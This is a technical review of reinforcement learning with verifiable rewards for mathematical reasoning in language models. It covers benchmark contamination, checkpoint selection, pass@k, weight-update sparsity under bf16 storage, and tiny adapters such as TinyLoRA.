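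Choosing the best checkpoint by its test scores inflates the result further. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the full pool, picking a separate checkpoint for each test, instead of one for all six, raised the MATH500 score from 78.6% to 81.0% and the AIME 2024 score from 25.8% to 34.6%. Both methods select checkpoints by test score, so the full effect of selection may be larger than these differences. The effect is small compared with a gain of 20 or 30 points on MATH500, but it can be as large as the whole gain on AIME.

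AIME scores are also unreliable because they vary between runs of the same model. Hochlehnert's team found that single-run scores on small tests had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points across random seeds. Moving the same model to a different computing cluster changed its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points. The team recommends averaging at least ten runs.

### Completing truncated problems

A model that has seen the test problems keeps that advantage even with better prompts and fairer baselines. *Reasoning or Memorization?* tested for this contamination by giving models only the first part of each problem. A model that has not seen the problem should not be able to write the rest word for word.

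One MATH500 problem is about counting the ways to write $2^{24}$ as a perfect power. Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly from its opening words, "For how many positive integers $n > 1$ is", and then solved it. Llama-3.1-8B continued with a different question. The table shows how often each model exactly reproduced the missing 40% of a question.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
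|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC (competition problems) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which was released after the Qwen2.5 models, Qwen scored 2.0% and Llama 1.0%. This is strong evidence that Qwen2.5's pretraining data included much of MATH500.

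But it does not show that the gain consists of recalled answers. Contamination raises the score both before and after training, and adds to the gain only if training makes the model recall more. Comparing gains on tests with different degrees of contamination gives a better idea of how much of the gain comes from recall. The next table compares these gains for the three 7-billion-parameter models that Hochlehnert's team tested, all trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

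| Test | Truncated problems completed by the untrained model (%) | Untrained score (%) | Scores of the three trained models (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6 | 64.3 | 76.5 to 79.4 | 12.2 to 15.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 20.7 | 22.7 to 30.7 | 2.0 to 10.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 8.7 | 7.8 to 10.7 | −0.9 to 2.0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 17.3 | 30.1 to 34.9 | 12.8 to 17.6 |

The difference between the two years of AIME fits the contamination explanation, and Hochlehnert's team takes it as a sign of overfitting. The Minerva Math results are inconsistent with that explanation, because the gains there were at least as large as on MATH500, even though the untrained model could complete only one of the 272 undergraduate science problems from its first 60%. Contamination is therefore unlikely to be the main source of the gain from correct rewards. A model may still have seen these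 problems in other wording, which a test of exact completion would miss.

### Freshly generated arithmetic

To test random rewards on problems that no model could have seen, the completion-test paper used a program that builds arithmetic expressions from the integers 0 to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes, with 1 to 20 operations. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on 700 expressions of a given length and tested on 300 others.

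The answers are often long decimals, so a reward for exact matches would almost never pay. The team used partial credit instead:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

Here $a$ is the model's answer, $b$ is the correct one and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 500 and the model gives 505, the first penalty is its full 0.5 and the second is 0.005, so the reward is 0.495. The model's answer is off by only 1% but earns about half of the full reward.

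Correct rewards improved the model steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and brought at most small gains on 5-step expressions, which faded on 10-step ones. Rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. The authors conclude that random rewards work for Qwen on MATH500 because of contamination rather than strong mathematical ability.

They also report that training with random rewards changed the model's wording less on MATH500 than on the new arithmetic problems. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between answers before and after training was 0.60 on MATH500 and about 0.25 on the arithmetic problems. This is weaker evidence, because overlap may differ between such different kinds of problem for many reasons.

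Results on other synthetic problems contradict the general conclusion that random rewards produce gains only when the benchmark is contaminated. *Probe with Participation Trophies* found that random rewards raised one OLMo-2 checkpoint's score by an average of 26.8 points on newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model can't have memorised. Contamination may still explain much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain on MATH500, since the arithmetic experiment with that model found no reliable benefit from random rewards. But that experiment also changed the type of problem and how much the score could rise through format correction, so it can't show how many points of the gain came from contamination.

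### Looking for recalled answers inside the model

*Spurious Rewards Paradox*, published at the ICML conference in 2026, looked for recall inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It first used perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For an answer $Y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $X$, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(Y \mid X) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t \mid X, y_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. During 150 steps of training on incorrect rewards, Qwen's perplexity on the correct MATH500 answers fell, while its perplexity on the full text, including the question, rose. Both perplexities rose for Llama and OLMo. The authors take Qwen's results as a sign that it was learning to retrieve stored answers directly from the questions, at the expense of its general language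 ability.

They then looked for the layers responsible. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. They copied internal values from the trained model into the untrained one, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the trained model's accuracy this restored. Copying feed-forward values restored more than copying attention values, and the effect stayed high up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. From this and several other measurements, they conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to it.

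To test the conclusion, they restored the feed-forward weights in layers 18 to 20 of the trained model to their values before training. Accuracy on the MATH500 questions they counted as leaked fell from 98% to 86%, while accuracy on questions unaffected by training hardly changed.

The weak point is how the team identified leaked questions. They counted every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, which would include any that it had learned to solve by reasoning. The untrained model also scored 78% on the leaked questions in this test, although a question counted as leaked only if the untrained model had got it wrong. The authors attribute this to contamination that existed before training. The score also means that the model could already answer many of these questions under slightly different conditions.

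A final experiment roughly estimates how much of the gain is recall. The team trained a detector for leaked questions and halved the activity of the 50 neurons in layer 19 most suspected of driving recall whenever the detector fired. It fired on 79 of the 128 MATH500 questions that the model newly solved, and the model then got 19 of those 79 wrong again. That is 15% of the newly solved questions, or 3.8 points on the whole test. The true share may be higher, because the intervention weakens recall without eliminating it. Scores on AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench stayed the same, but the detector never fired there, so those results don't show that the intervention leaves real reasoning intact.

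The paper also treats Minerva Math as contaminated because spurious rewards changed its score so much. The completion test found almost no evidence of memorised problems in that benchmark, so the two papers disagree about which benchmarks are contaminated.

### Pass@k and latent ability

Training may also make correct solutions more frequent without adding new ones. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argued that current RLVR does only this, and that base models can already produce all the reasoning paths of their trained versions. It compared the two by pass@k across several model families, sizes and algorithms. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models solved more problems when given many attempts.

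Wang's team sees its own result as support for this view, because a single problem can add almost no knowledge.

An invented example shows what a crossing means. Suppose a base model solves each problem in one half of a test with probability 0.6 and each problem in the other half with probability 0.02. Training raises the probability to 0.95 for every problem in the first half. In the second half, it raises the probability to 0.1 for half of the problems and lowers it to 0.0005 for the rest.

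| Attempts per problem ($k$) | 1 | 8 | 32 | 256 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, pass@k (%) | 31.0 | 57.4 | 73.8 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Trained model, pass@k (%) | 50.0 | 64.3 | 74.5 | 78.0 | 99.8 |

The curves cross just after 32 attempts. This shows that training made some solutions much rarer, and that someone who can make 256 attempts and check them would do better with the base model. It doesn't show that training only sharpened what was already likely, since a quarter of the problems became five times easier. It also doesn't show that the trained model has permanently lost the ability to solve the other quarter, since it solves nearly all of them with 10,000 attempts.

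The example also shows why "already present in the base model" needs a number attached. A model that samples from its full distribution gives every possible text some probability, so any solution is present if the number of attempts is large enough. At large $k$, guessing matters too. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and blind guessing would hit the right one at least once in 256 attempts with probability

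$$1 - 0.999^{256} \approx 0.23$$

For 1,024 attempts it is 64%. A correct final answer at these values of $k$ is weak evidence of a correct solution.

Hochlehnert's team looked for the loss of variety at up to ten attempts and reports that it found no consistent one. Averaging its published figures over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 gives the following changes from each model's starting point, in points:

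| Model | Training | Pass@1 | Pass@5 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | +6.5 | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| II-Thought | Reinforcement learning | +3.2 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| Open-RS3 | Reinforcement learning | −0.1 | −0.1 | +1.1 |
| S1.1-7B | SFT on another model's solutions | +7.8 | +10.3 | +11.2 |

There is no large loss, but the two reinforcement-learning models that clearly gained on one attempt had lost their advantage by ten attempts, while the advantage from SFT grew. This is consistent with the claim that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions more frequent, whereas training on another model's solutions can add new ones. Each test has only 30 or 40 problems, so the figures are uncertain.

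In the arithmetic experiment, however, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with correct rewards scored higher than the best of 16 answers from the untrained model. Training had therefore done more than make the model reliably give an answer it could already find in 16 attempts. The authors think it learned to combine single calculations, which it already did well, into longer ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not exceed its own best-of-16 score. The untrained Qwen model might have matched the trained one if given several hundred attempts instead of 16.

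Longer training could in principle widen the range of problems a model can solve, because a run samples far more often than any pass@k test does. A solution with probability 0.0005 has only a 12% chance of appearing in 256 attempts. A run that samples 1,024 responses per step on that problem would find the solution about once every two steps and reinforce it strongly each time. But with 16 responses per problem, the chance of finding it in one pass through the data is only 0.8%. Whether a longer run widens the range therefore depends on how many attempts the hard problems receive, which the number of steps alone does not determine.

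*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), the most recent result, uses pass@k to find problems at or beyond a model's limit, gives the model guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning to consolidate what it learned. The paper reports higher pass@1 and higher pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. This does not refute the claim about ordinary RLVR, because the teacher supplies outside information. But it does mean that a crossing is a property of particular training methods rather than of reinforcement learning in general.

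### What a user gains

Corrected baselines and better-chosen checkpoints make no difference to users, because they affect only the measurement. Recalled test answers help only a user who happens to ask a question from the test.

Format correction helps anyone who uses the default prompt, because a model that breaks off in 40% of its answers is much less useful than one that finishes them. A user who knows a better prompt can get part of this gain without training, and how much depends on the model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored only 3.8 points higher on MATH500 when trained on the wind problem than when given it in the prompt. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the difference was 13.8 points.

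The value of more frequent correct answers depends on whether the user can check them. If training raises the probability of a correct solution from 5% to 50%, a user with a reliable checker needs 2 attempts on average instead of 20. Without a checker, the user can't tell which of the 20 attempts is right, so the model has gone from nearly useless to right half the time. Most questions that people ask a model have no known answer to check against. For those questions, a higher pass@1 on new problems is a gain in what the model can do, even if the base model had a higher pass@256.

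## How many weights change during training

In comparisons of published models before and after reinforcement learning, most of the stored weights are identical. This seems to support the idea that reinforcement learning mainly brings out abilities a model already has, which might require changing only a few weights. But the number of changed weights depends heavily on the number format in which they are stored and on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves them.

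### Counting unchanged weights

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, defined update sparsity as the share of weights that stay the same:

$$\operatorname{sparsity}(\theta^0, \theta^1) = 1 - \frac{\lVert \theta^1 - \theta^0 \rVert_0}{n}$$

Here $\theta^0$ and $\theta^1$ are the weights before and after training, $n$ is the number of weights, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts the nonzero entries. A sparsity of 80% means one weight in five changed. The team treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001.

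A comparison of public checkpoints from several model families and training algorithms found that between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Some of the algorithms, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), learn from pairs of preferred and rejected answers rather than from answers checked for correctness.

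| Trained model | Algorithm | Unchanged weights (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 68.5 |
| Eurus-2 7B | PRIME (also rewards intermediate steps) | 77.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO | 86.0 |
| Tülu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2 |

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the most striking case because DeepSeek trained it directly from a base model for more than 8,000 steps. The paper's appendix lists a Mistral model with 53.2% of its weights unchanged, well below the range in the main text.

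The changed weights were spread across nearly all the weight matrices, and the updates had almost full rank, from 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in it, and LoRA keeps this number small in its updates. But an update can have full rank even when few weights change. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million entries, and changing 4,096 of them, one in each row and column, is enough. Even tiny changes can raise the rank, so rounding errors alone can turn a low-rank update into a full-rank one.

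### Retraining only the changed weights

To test whether the unchanged weights mattered, Mukherjee and colleagues recorded which weights had changed by the end of a full run. They then repeated the run from the same starting model, with the same data and settings, but updated only those weights. With PRIME, the retrained model scored 72.2% on MATH500, compared with 69.8% for the original run. With DPO, it averaged 41.9% over five tests, compared with 40.3%. Freezing the other weights therefore did not lower these scores. However, this differs from choosing a few weights to train in advance, because the team needed a full run to identify them.

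The authors also argue that retraining only the subnetwork produces nearly the same model, because 94.0% of the weights matched in the DPO experiment and 90.5% in the PRIME experiment. Most of this agreement is automatic, since the weights outside the subnetwork did not change in the first run and could not change in the second. If the subnetwork was 20% of the weights, as in another PRIME run the team analysed, then 80% of the weights would match automatically, and the 9.5% that did not match would be nearly half of the subnetwork.

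All the weights matched when the team widened the tolerance to 0.0001. But the learning rate in both experiments was 0.0000005, so a weight would typically need about 200 updates in the same direction to move that far. At that tolerance, the trained model might also look almost identical to the untrained one.

Separate runs tend to change the same weights. Two DPO runs that differed only in their random seed each changed 36.7% of the weights. About 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with the 36.7% expected if the two sets were independent. The authors suggest that the pretrained model contains a subnetwork that different kinds of training can partly share.

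A simpler explanation is that some weights change more easily than others. Suppose half of the weights change with probability 0.66 and the other half with probability 0.07, independently in each run. Each run then changes 36.5% of the weights, and the expected overlap is

$$\frac{0.66^2 + 0.07^2}{0.66 + 0.07} \approx 0.60$$

This matches the observed overlap without any special subnetwork. One reason why some weights change more easily is the way computers store them.

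### How 16-bit storage hides small updates

The bf16 format has 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next, so the gaps between values are wider for larger weights. A weight of 0.02, for example, lies between 1/64 and 1/32, where neighbouring values are $1/64 \div 128 \approx 0.00012$ apart.

Trainers usually keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights. They apply each update to this copy, then round it to bf16 to run the model. A weight that starts exactly on a bf16 value has to move half a gap, about 0.00006, before the rounded value changes. With updates of 0.000003, a typical size in reinforcement learning, this takes

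$$\frac{0.000061}{0.000003} \approx 20 \text{ updates}$$

if they all point in the same direction. If their directions are random, the typical distance grows only with the square root of the number of updates, so it takes about $20^2 = 400$. The master copy can therefore change at every step while the bf16 value stays the same for hundreds. If a trainer keeps only the bf16 weights, updates that are too small are lost altogether.

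The same arithmetic may explain why layer-normalisation weights, which rescale the signals inside a model, hardly ever changed in Mukherjee's comparisons. These weights usually start pretraining at 1. The rounded value of a weight just above 1 changes only after about 1,300 such updates in the same direction.

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) measured how many weights change at each training step in five Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. About 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the bf16 values stayed the same. The small number of changed values therefore does not mean that training affects only a few weights.

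They trace it to Adam, the usual optimizer. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the gradient's typical recent size, so most updates are no larger than about the learning rate, however large the gradient is. At a learning rate of 0.000003, a single update is usually too small to change the bf16 value of a weight larger than about 0.0008. Between 94.8% and 97.6% of the weights in these models were larger than that.

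Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, compared the master copy with lower-precision copies during GRPO training of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model:

| Format | Weights that changed per step (%) |
|---|---|
| 32-bit master copy | 99.46 |
| FP16 (16-bit, with finer spacing than bf16) | 2.43 |
| bf16 | 0.61 |
| FP8 (8-bit) | 0.07 |

The same updates changed fewer than one in a thousand weights in bf16 but nearly all of them in another format. The bf16 results were similar for four other kinds of reinforcement learning. In models of up to 671 billion parameters, at least 98% of the bf16 weights stayed the same at each step.

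*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) found that the sparsity mostly vanishes with 32-bit storage, but task performance does not improve. The small number of changed weights is therefore largely a result of 16-bit rounding, which hides other changes.

### A more exact count

With a tolerance of 0.00001, Mukherjee also missed some changes large enough to appear in bf16. For weights smaller than about 0.002, adjacent bf16 values are less than 0.00001 apart, so a weight could move to the next value and still count as unchanged. Zhu and colleagues instead used a tolerance of 0.1% of the weight's size. Different bf16 values always differ by more than that, so this test counts every change in the stored values.

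The tolerance strongly affects the measured share of unchanged weights for some models. In the appendix of Mukherjee's paper, tightening it to 0.00000001 lowered that share from 80.8% to 52.5% for one model trained with PPO, but only from 68.5% to 68.1% for DeepSeekMath. The same effect appears between papers. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, used the older tolerance and found that 77.4% of the weights in DeepScaleR were unchanged, while Zhu and colleagues found 53.8% for the same model.

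In the recount, reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left between 0.6% and 18.8%. The difference is therefore real, but it does not hold for every model. Wu and colleagues list one SFT model with 60.4% of its weights unchanged and one reinforcement-learning model with only 46.5% unchanged.

### Which weights move

Zhu and colleagues also compared which weights changed in five models trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with different data and algorithms. The changes overlapped across the models more than chance would predict and formed stripes along certain rows and columns of the weight matrices. Small weights changed more often than chance would predict, and what the researchers call principal weights changed less often. Principal weights are the largest entries in an approximation of each matrix built from its strongest components. Earlier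 research had found that disturbing such weights sharply reduces a model's reasoning performance.

Their explanation has three parts. Each update changes the model's output probabilities only slightly, which limits how far the weights can move. The structure of the pretrained model then steers the movement away from the principal weights. Finally, bf16 rounding hides the smallest changes.

To test the role of the model's structure, the team rearranged the weights in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing its outputs. After training, the overlap between the positions of the weights that changed and those that changed in an ordinary run fell to chance in those two layers but remained high in the others. This shows that the pattern depends on how the starting weights are arranged. Rounding could still play a major role, because the rearrangement also changed which positions held small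 weights.

The authors argue that rounding alone can't explain the sparsity, since the 32-bit master copy accumulates small updates until they become visible. That is true if the updates mostly point in the same direction. One of their standard runs made 1,280 updates at a learning rate of 0.000001. If all of them pointed the same way, a weight would move by about 0.0013, or ten gaps for a weight near 0.02. If their directions were random, the typical movement would be

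$$\sqrt{1280} \times 0.000001 \approx 0.000036$$

which is less than half a gap. Most weights of that size would then keep their bf16 value to the end of the run. High sparsity therefore requires updates that largely cancel out, but not that training leaves most weights alone.

Two training runs can change many of the same weights but move them in unrelated directions. Wu and colleagues compared pairs of models trained from the same starting point and found that their updates were nearly orthogonal in almost every layer, meaning that they had very little direction in common. Merging two 7-billion-parameter models by standard methods, such as averaging their weights, produced a model that scored lower on school mathematics problems than the average of the two models' scores.

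### Learning rate and training data

More weights change when the learning rate is higher. When Zhu and colleagues raised it, most of the sparsity disappeared. Miahi and Belilovsky saw the same relationship within single runs. They increased the learning rate from zero to its full value over the first 20 steps, and the share of unchanged weights fell to its lowest point around step 20 before recovering over the next 20 to 30 steps as Adam's running averages settled.

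Reinforcement learning becomes unstable when the learning rate is too high, which in these experiments meant above about 0.000005. SFT typically uses higher learning rates, so this probably explains part of the difference in sparsity between the two methods.

The training text also affects how many weights change. When Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own answers, keeping only those that passed a check, 91.2% of the weights stayed the same, even though the method was SFT rather than reinforcement learning. Repeating the sampling and training over several rounds, as another team had done, left 69.4% unchanged. By contrast, DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged in two models. This suggests that the share of weights that change depends less on whether the method is reinforcement learning than on how close the training text is to what the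 model already writes. But the comparison relies partly on public checkpoints, which may also differ in learning rate and length of training.

The authors' explanation is that text the model already gives a high probability requires little change to the weights. With Adam, however, smaller gradients alone do not lead to smaller updates. Updates on the model's own answers may instead vary more in direction from one batch to the next, so more of them cancel out. None of these studies measured this variation directly.

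The KL penalty made little difference. In GRPO runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 69.8% of the weights were unchanged with it and 68.8% without it.

### Sparsity over a training run

More weights change as a run continues. Mukherjee and colleagues examined 21 checkpoints from a PRIME run and found that the share of weights equal to their original values fell gradually and began to level off at around 80%. About 72% of the weights were unchanged at every checkpoint. Another 8% changed but returned to their original values by the end, and 20% ended at different values.

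Weights that change and later return to their original values make a count of changed weights between two checkpoints hard to interpret. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints misses these weights, while adding up the counts from each interval counts many weights more than once.

The slowdown occurs partly because the same weights keep changing. If a random 0.6% of the weights changed at each step, 45% would have changed at least once after 100 steps and 84% after 300. But Hu and colleagues found that by the tenth step they tracked, around three-quarters of the weights that changed had already changed at an earlier step. In the bf16 recount, only 62% of the weights had changed in a model trained for more than 3,000 steps.

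It is unclear whether sparsity eventually stops falling. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had 86% sparsity after 8,000 steps, which suggests that sparsity can stay high through long training. But that model is far larger than the others, and larger models in the same family tend to have higher sparsity, so the comparison can't separate the effects of size and training length.

### Sending only the changed weights

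Whatever its cause, update sparsity can reduce the amount of data sent between machines during training. Large reinforcement-learning systems often train the model on one set of machines and sample responses on another, so they have to keep sending new weights from the first set to the second. In one system that Miahi and Belilovsky describe, sending a 32-billion-parameter model to distant machines took 14 minutes on average.

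Since the sampling machines run the model in bf16, the trainer needs to send only the bf16 values that changed, along with their positions. The sampling machines then reconstruct exactly the same model. With compression, this reduced the data sent by a factor of about 60 to 101 in Hu's tests on models of 8 to 671 billion parameters.

Miahi and Belilovsky used the same idea in a live system over the public internet. The sampling machines needed only the changed values, so the average transfer was 108 MB, compared with 14 GB for a complete 7-billion-parameter model. Validation scores still rose by 50.1 points on MATH and 49.4 points on a programming test. The changed values are a small share of the model, but even 1% of a 7-billion-parameter model is 70 million weights.

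### Changed weights and changes in capability

The clearest evidence that the number of changed weights does not measure capability comes from two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base that Zhu and colleagues describe as matched in mathematics performance. SFT changed 81% of the weights in one version, while reinforcement learning changed 32% in the other.

Wu and colleagues found that as PPO training of a 1-billion-parameter and a 4-billion-parameter model continued, the number of changed weights grew but accuracy went up and down.

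The distance the weights move, like the number that change, does not determine how much capability a model gains. In the random-token experiments by Mao and colleagues, removing the mathematics instruction from the prompt prevented any large gain, although the weights moved about as far as they did with the instruction. The gain depends on how the changes affect the model's outputs, which cannot be inferred from their number or total size.

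A developer therefore can't justify skipping an evaluation because few weights have changed. If no stored weights have changed since the last test, the model is the same and doesn't need retesting. But a normal training step changes millions of weights, and neither the roughly 1% that change in bf16 nor the 99% that change in the master copy indicates how much the score has changed.

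## How few trained parameters are enough

Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts billions of weights, even if 16-bit rounding hides most of the changes. Researchers can instead freeze the model and train only a small addition called an adapter. The adapter's size then limits how much training can add to the model. For one Qwen model, an adapter of 13 numbers produced about two-thirds of the gain from full training.

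### From LoRA to TinyLoRA

The standard adapter is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapted matrix is

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. Training changes only $A$ and $B$, which together have $r(d+k)$ entries, so the rank $r$ sets the size of the adapter. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-1 adapter has only 8,192 parameters.

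A language model has hundreds of such matrices, so rank-1 LoRA still trains about 2.5 million parameters in Qwen2.5-7B. A variant, LoRA-XS, gets lower by reusing the structure of $W$. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into directions ordered by strength. LoRA-XS freezes the $r$ strongest and trains only a small matrix $R$ that recombines them:

$$W' = W + U\Sigma R V^{\top}$$

$R$ has $r^2$ entries, so at rank 1 there is one parameter per matrix, or 196 for Qwen2.5-7B.

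Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went below this with TinyLoRA. They replaced $R$ with a weighted sum of fixed random matrices:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i$$

Training adjusts only the $u$ numbers $v_i$, and several weight matrices can share them. If up to 16 matrices share one number, 196 matrices need 13 numbers. If all 196 share one number, that number controls the whole update. Each trained number shifts many weights, in proportions fixed before training.

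### Thirteen parameters

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with 7,500 training examples. They made three passes over the problems and sampled four responses per problem each time, for a total of about 90,000 responses. Training 13 parameters, or 26 bytes in bf16, raised the score from 76% to 91%. Training 120 parameters raised it to 95%, and training a single parameter added about 4 points. For each adapter size, the team tried seven learning rates and reported the best result, averaged over three random seeds.

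The 15-point gain depends on a low starting score. Elsewhere in the same paper, the untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K, a figure taken from another team's evaluation. A version with 13 trained parameters, trained on harder problems, scores 91.8%, a gain of 3.6 points. As with MATH500, much of the apparent gain comes from how researchers test the untrained model.

For harder benchmarks, the team trained on 8,523 difficult mathematics problems, with eight responses per problem. The average below covers GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva Math, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

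| Model | Trained parameters | MATH500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | Average of six tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| | 13 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| | 196 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
| | All | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0 | 55.0 | 2.1 | 32.7 |
| | 16 | 64.0 | 3.0 | 37.1 |
| | 252 | 66.4 | 13.3 | 45.0 |
| | All | 69.0 | 15.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0 | 63.6 | 13.3 | 37.2 |
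| | 196 | 62.0 | 20.0 | 43.7 |
| | 392 | 74.8 | 26.7 | 52.8 |
| | All | 80.2 | 40.0 | 59.5 |

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, training 13 parameters gave 66% of the average gain from full training, and training 196 gave 87%. These shares are approximate because the scores for the untrained and fully trained models come from another team. Qwen2.5-Math-7B needed a larger adapter, since training 196 parameters gave only 29% of its full gain.

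Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) worked much less well with so few trained parameters. It brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 83% on GSM8K with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that SFT has to fit every detail of a written solution, relevant or not, while a reward picks out what matters for correctness.

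Their two methods also used different training text: SFT used the dataset's solutions, while reinforcement learning used the model's own. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained TinyLoRA adapters for Qwen3.5-4B by on-policy distillation, in which a stronger teacher model gives feedback on every token of the student's own answers. In mathematics, this produced about 10% more reward than direct reinforcement learning in the same number of steps. Detailed supervision can therefore work well in a tiny adapter, and SFT's disadvantage may come largely from training on text the model did not write.

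### Other model families

Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. Llama barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters and needed about 500 to reach 85% on GSM8K. Within the Qwen2.5-Instruct family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to come within 5% of the fully trained score. Morris and colleagues predict from this trend that training only a handful of parameters may be enough for many tasks in models with trillions of parameters, but they did not test any model near that size.

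In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) independently tested TinyLoRA on ten models, using the same evaluation setup for trained and untrained versions. Training four parameters with GRPO raised the Qwen2.5-7B base model's MATH500 score by 6.9 points. The gain was 16.9 points with 256 parameters and 28.5 with a rank-32 LoRA of 81 million parameters. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gains were 8.5, 21.7 and 30.4 points. In both models, four parameters gave about a quarter of the gain from the rank-32 LoRA.

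Base models from three other families, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, gained at most 1.9 points with four parameters or fewer. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, even the 81-million-parameter LoRA added only 2.9 points on MATH500, while the 13 parameters trained by Morris and colleagues appeared to add 10. The starting scores may explain the difference. Kulkarni's team also limited answers to 1,024 tokens, a third of Morris's limit, which could have prevented gains from longer reasoning.

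### Rank-one LoRA

Rank-1 LoRA trains many more parameters than TinyLoRA, but the evidence for it outside the Qwen family is stronger. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, compared LoRA with full training over a range of ranks and learning rates. It used the Llama-3.1-8B base model because Qwen's mathematical pretraining makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds. On MATH and GSM8K, rank 1 matched the best result of full training to within the noise. Qwen3-8B-Base, trained on a larger and harder dataset, also learned at almost the same pace with every adapter size. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full training, so a comparison at equal learning rates would put LoRA at a disadvantage.

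In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on two GPUs. Their best checkpoint scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, up from 23.3%, and cost about $9 to train and evaluate. The gain is only six problems out of 30, and selecting the best checkpoint may overstate it. They suggest that LoRA quickly teaches the model the form of reasoning that earns rewards while leaving most of its knowledge unchanged.

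### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a model's internal state at a given layer. It is the same for every token and prompt, so it can strengthen or weaken features but can't adjust to the problem. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained one vector per layer with reinforcement learning and froze everything else. For Llama-3.1-8B, that is 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers, or about 131,000 parameters. The table shows MATH500 scores after training on MATH.

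| Model | Untrained (%) | Steering vectors (%) | Rank-4 LoRA (%) | Full training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7 | 65.3 | 69.4 | 70.4 |
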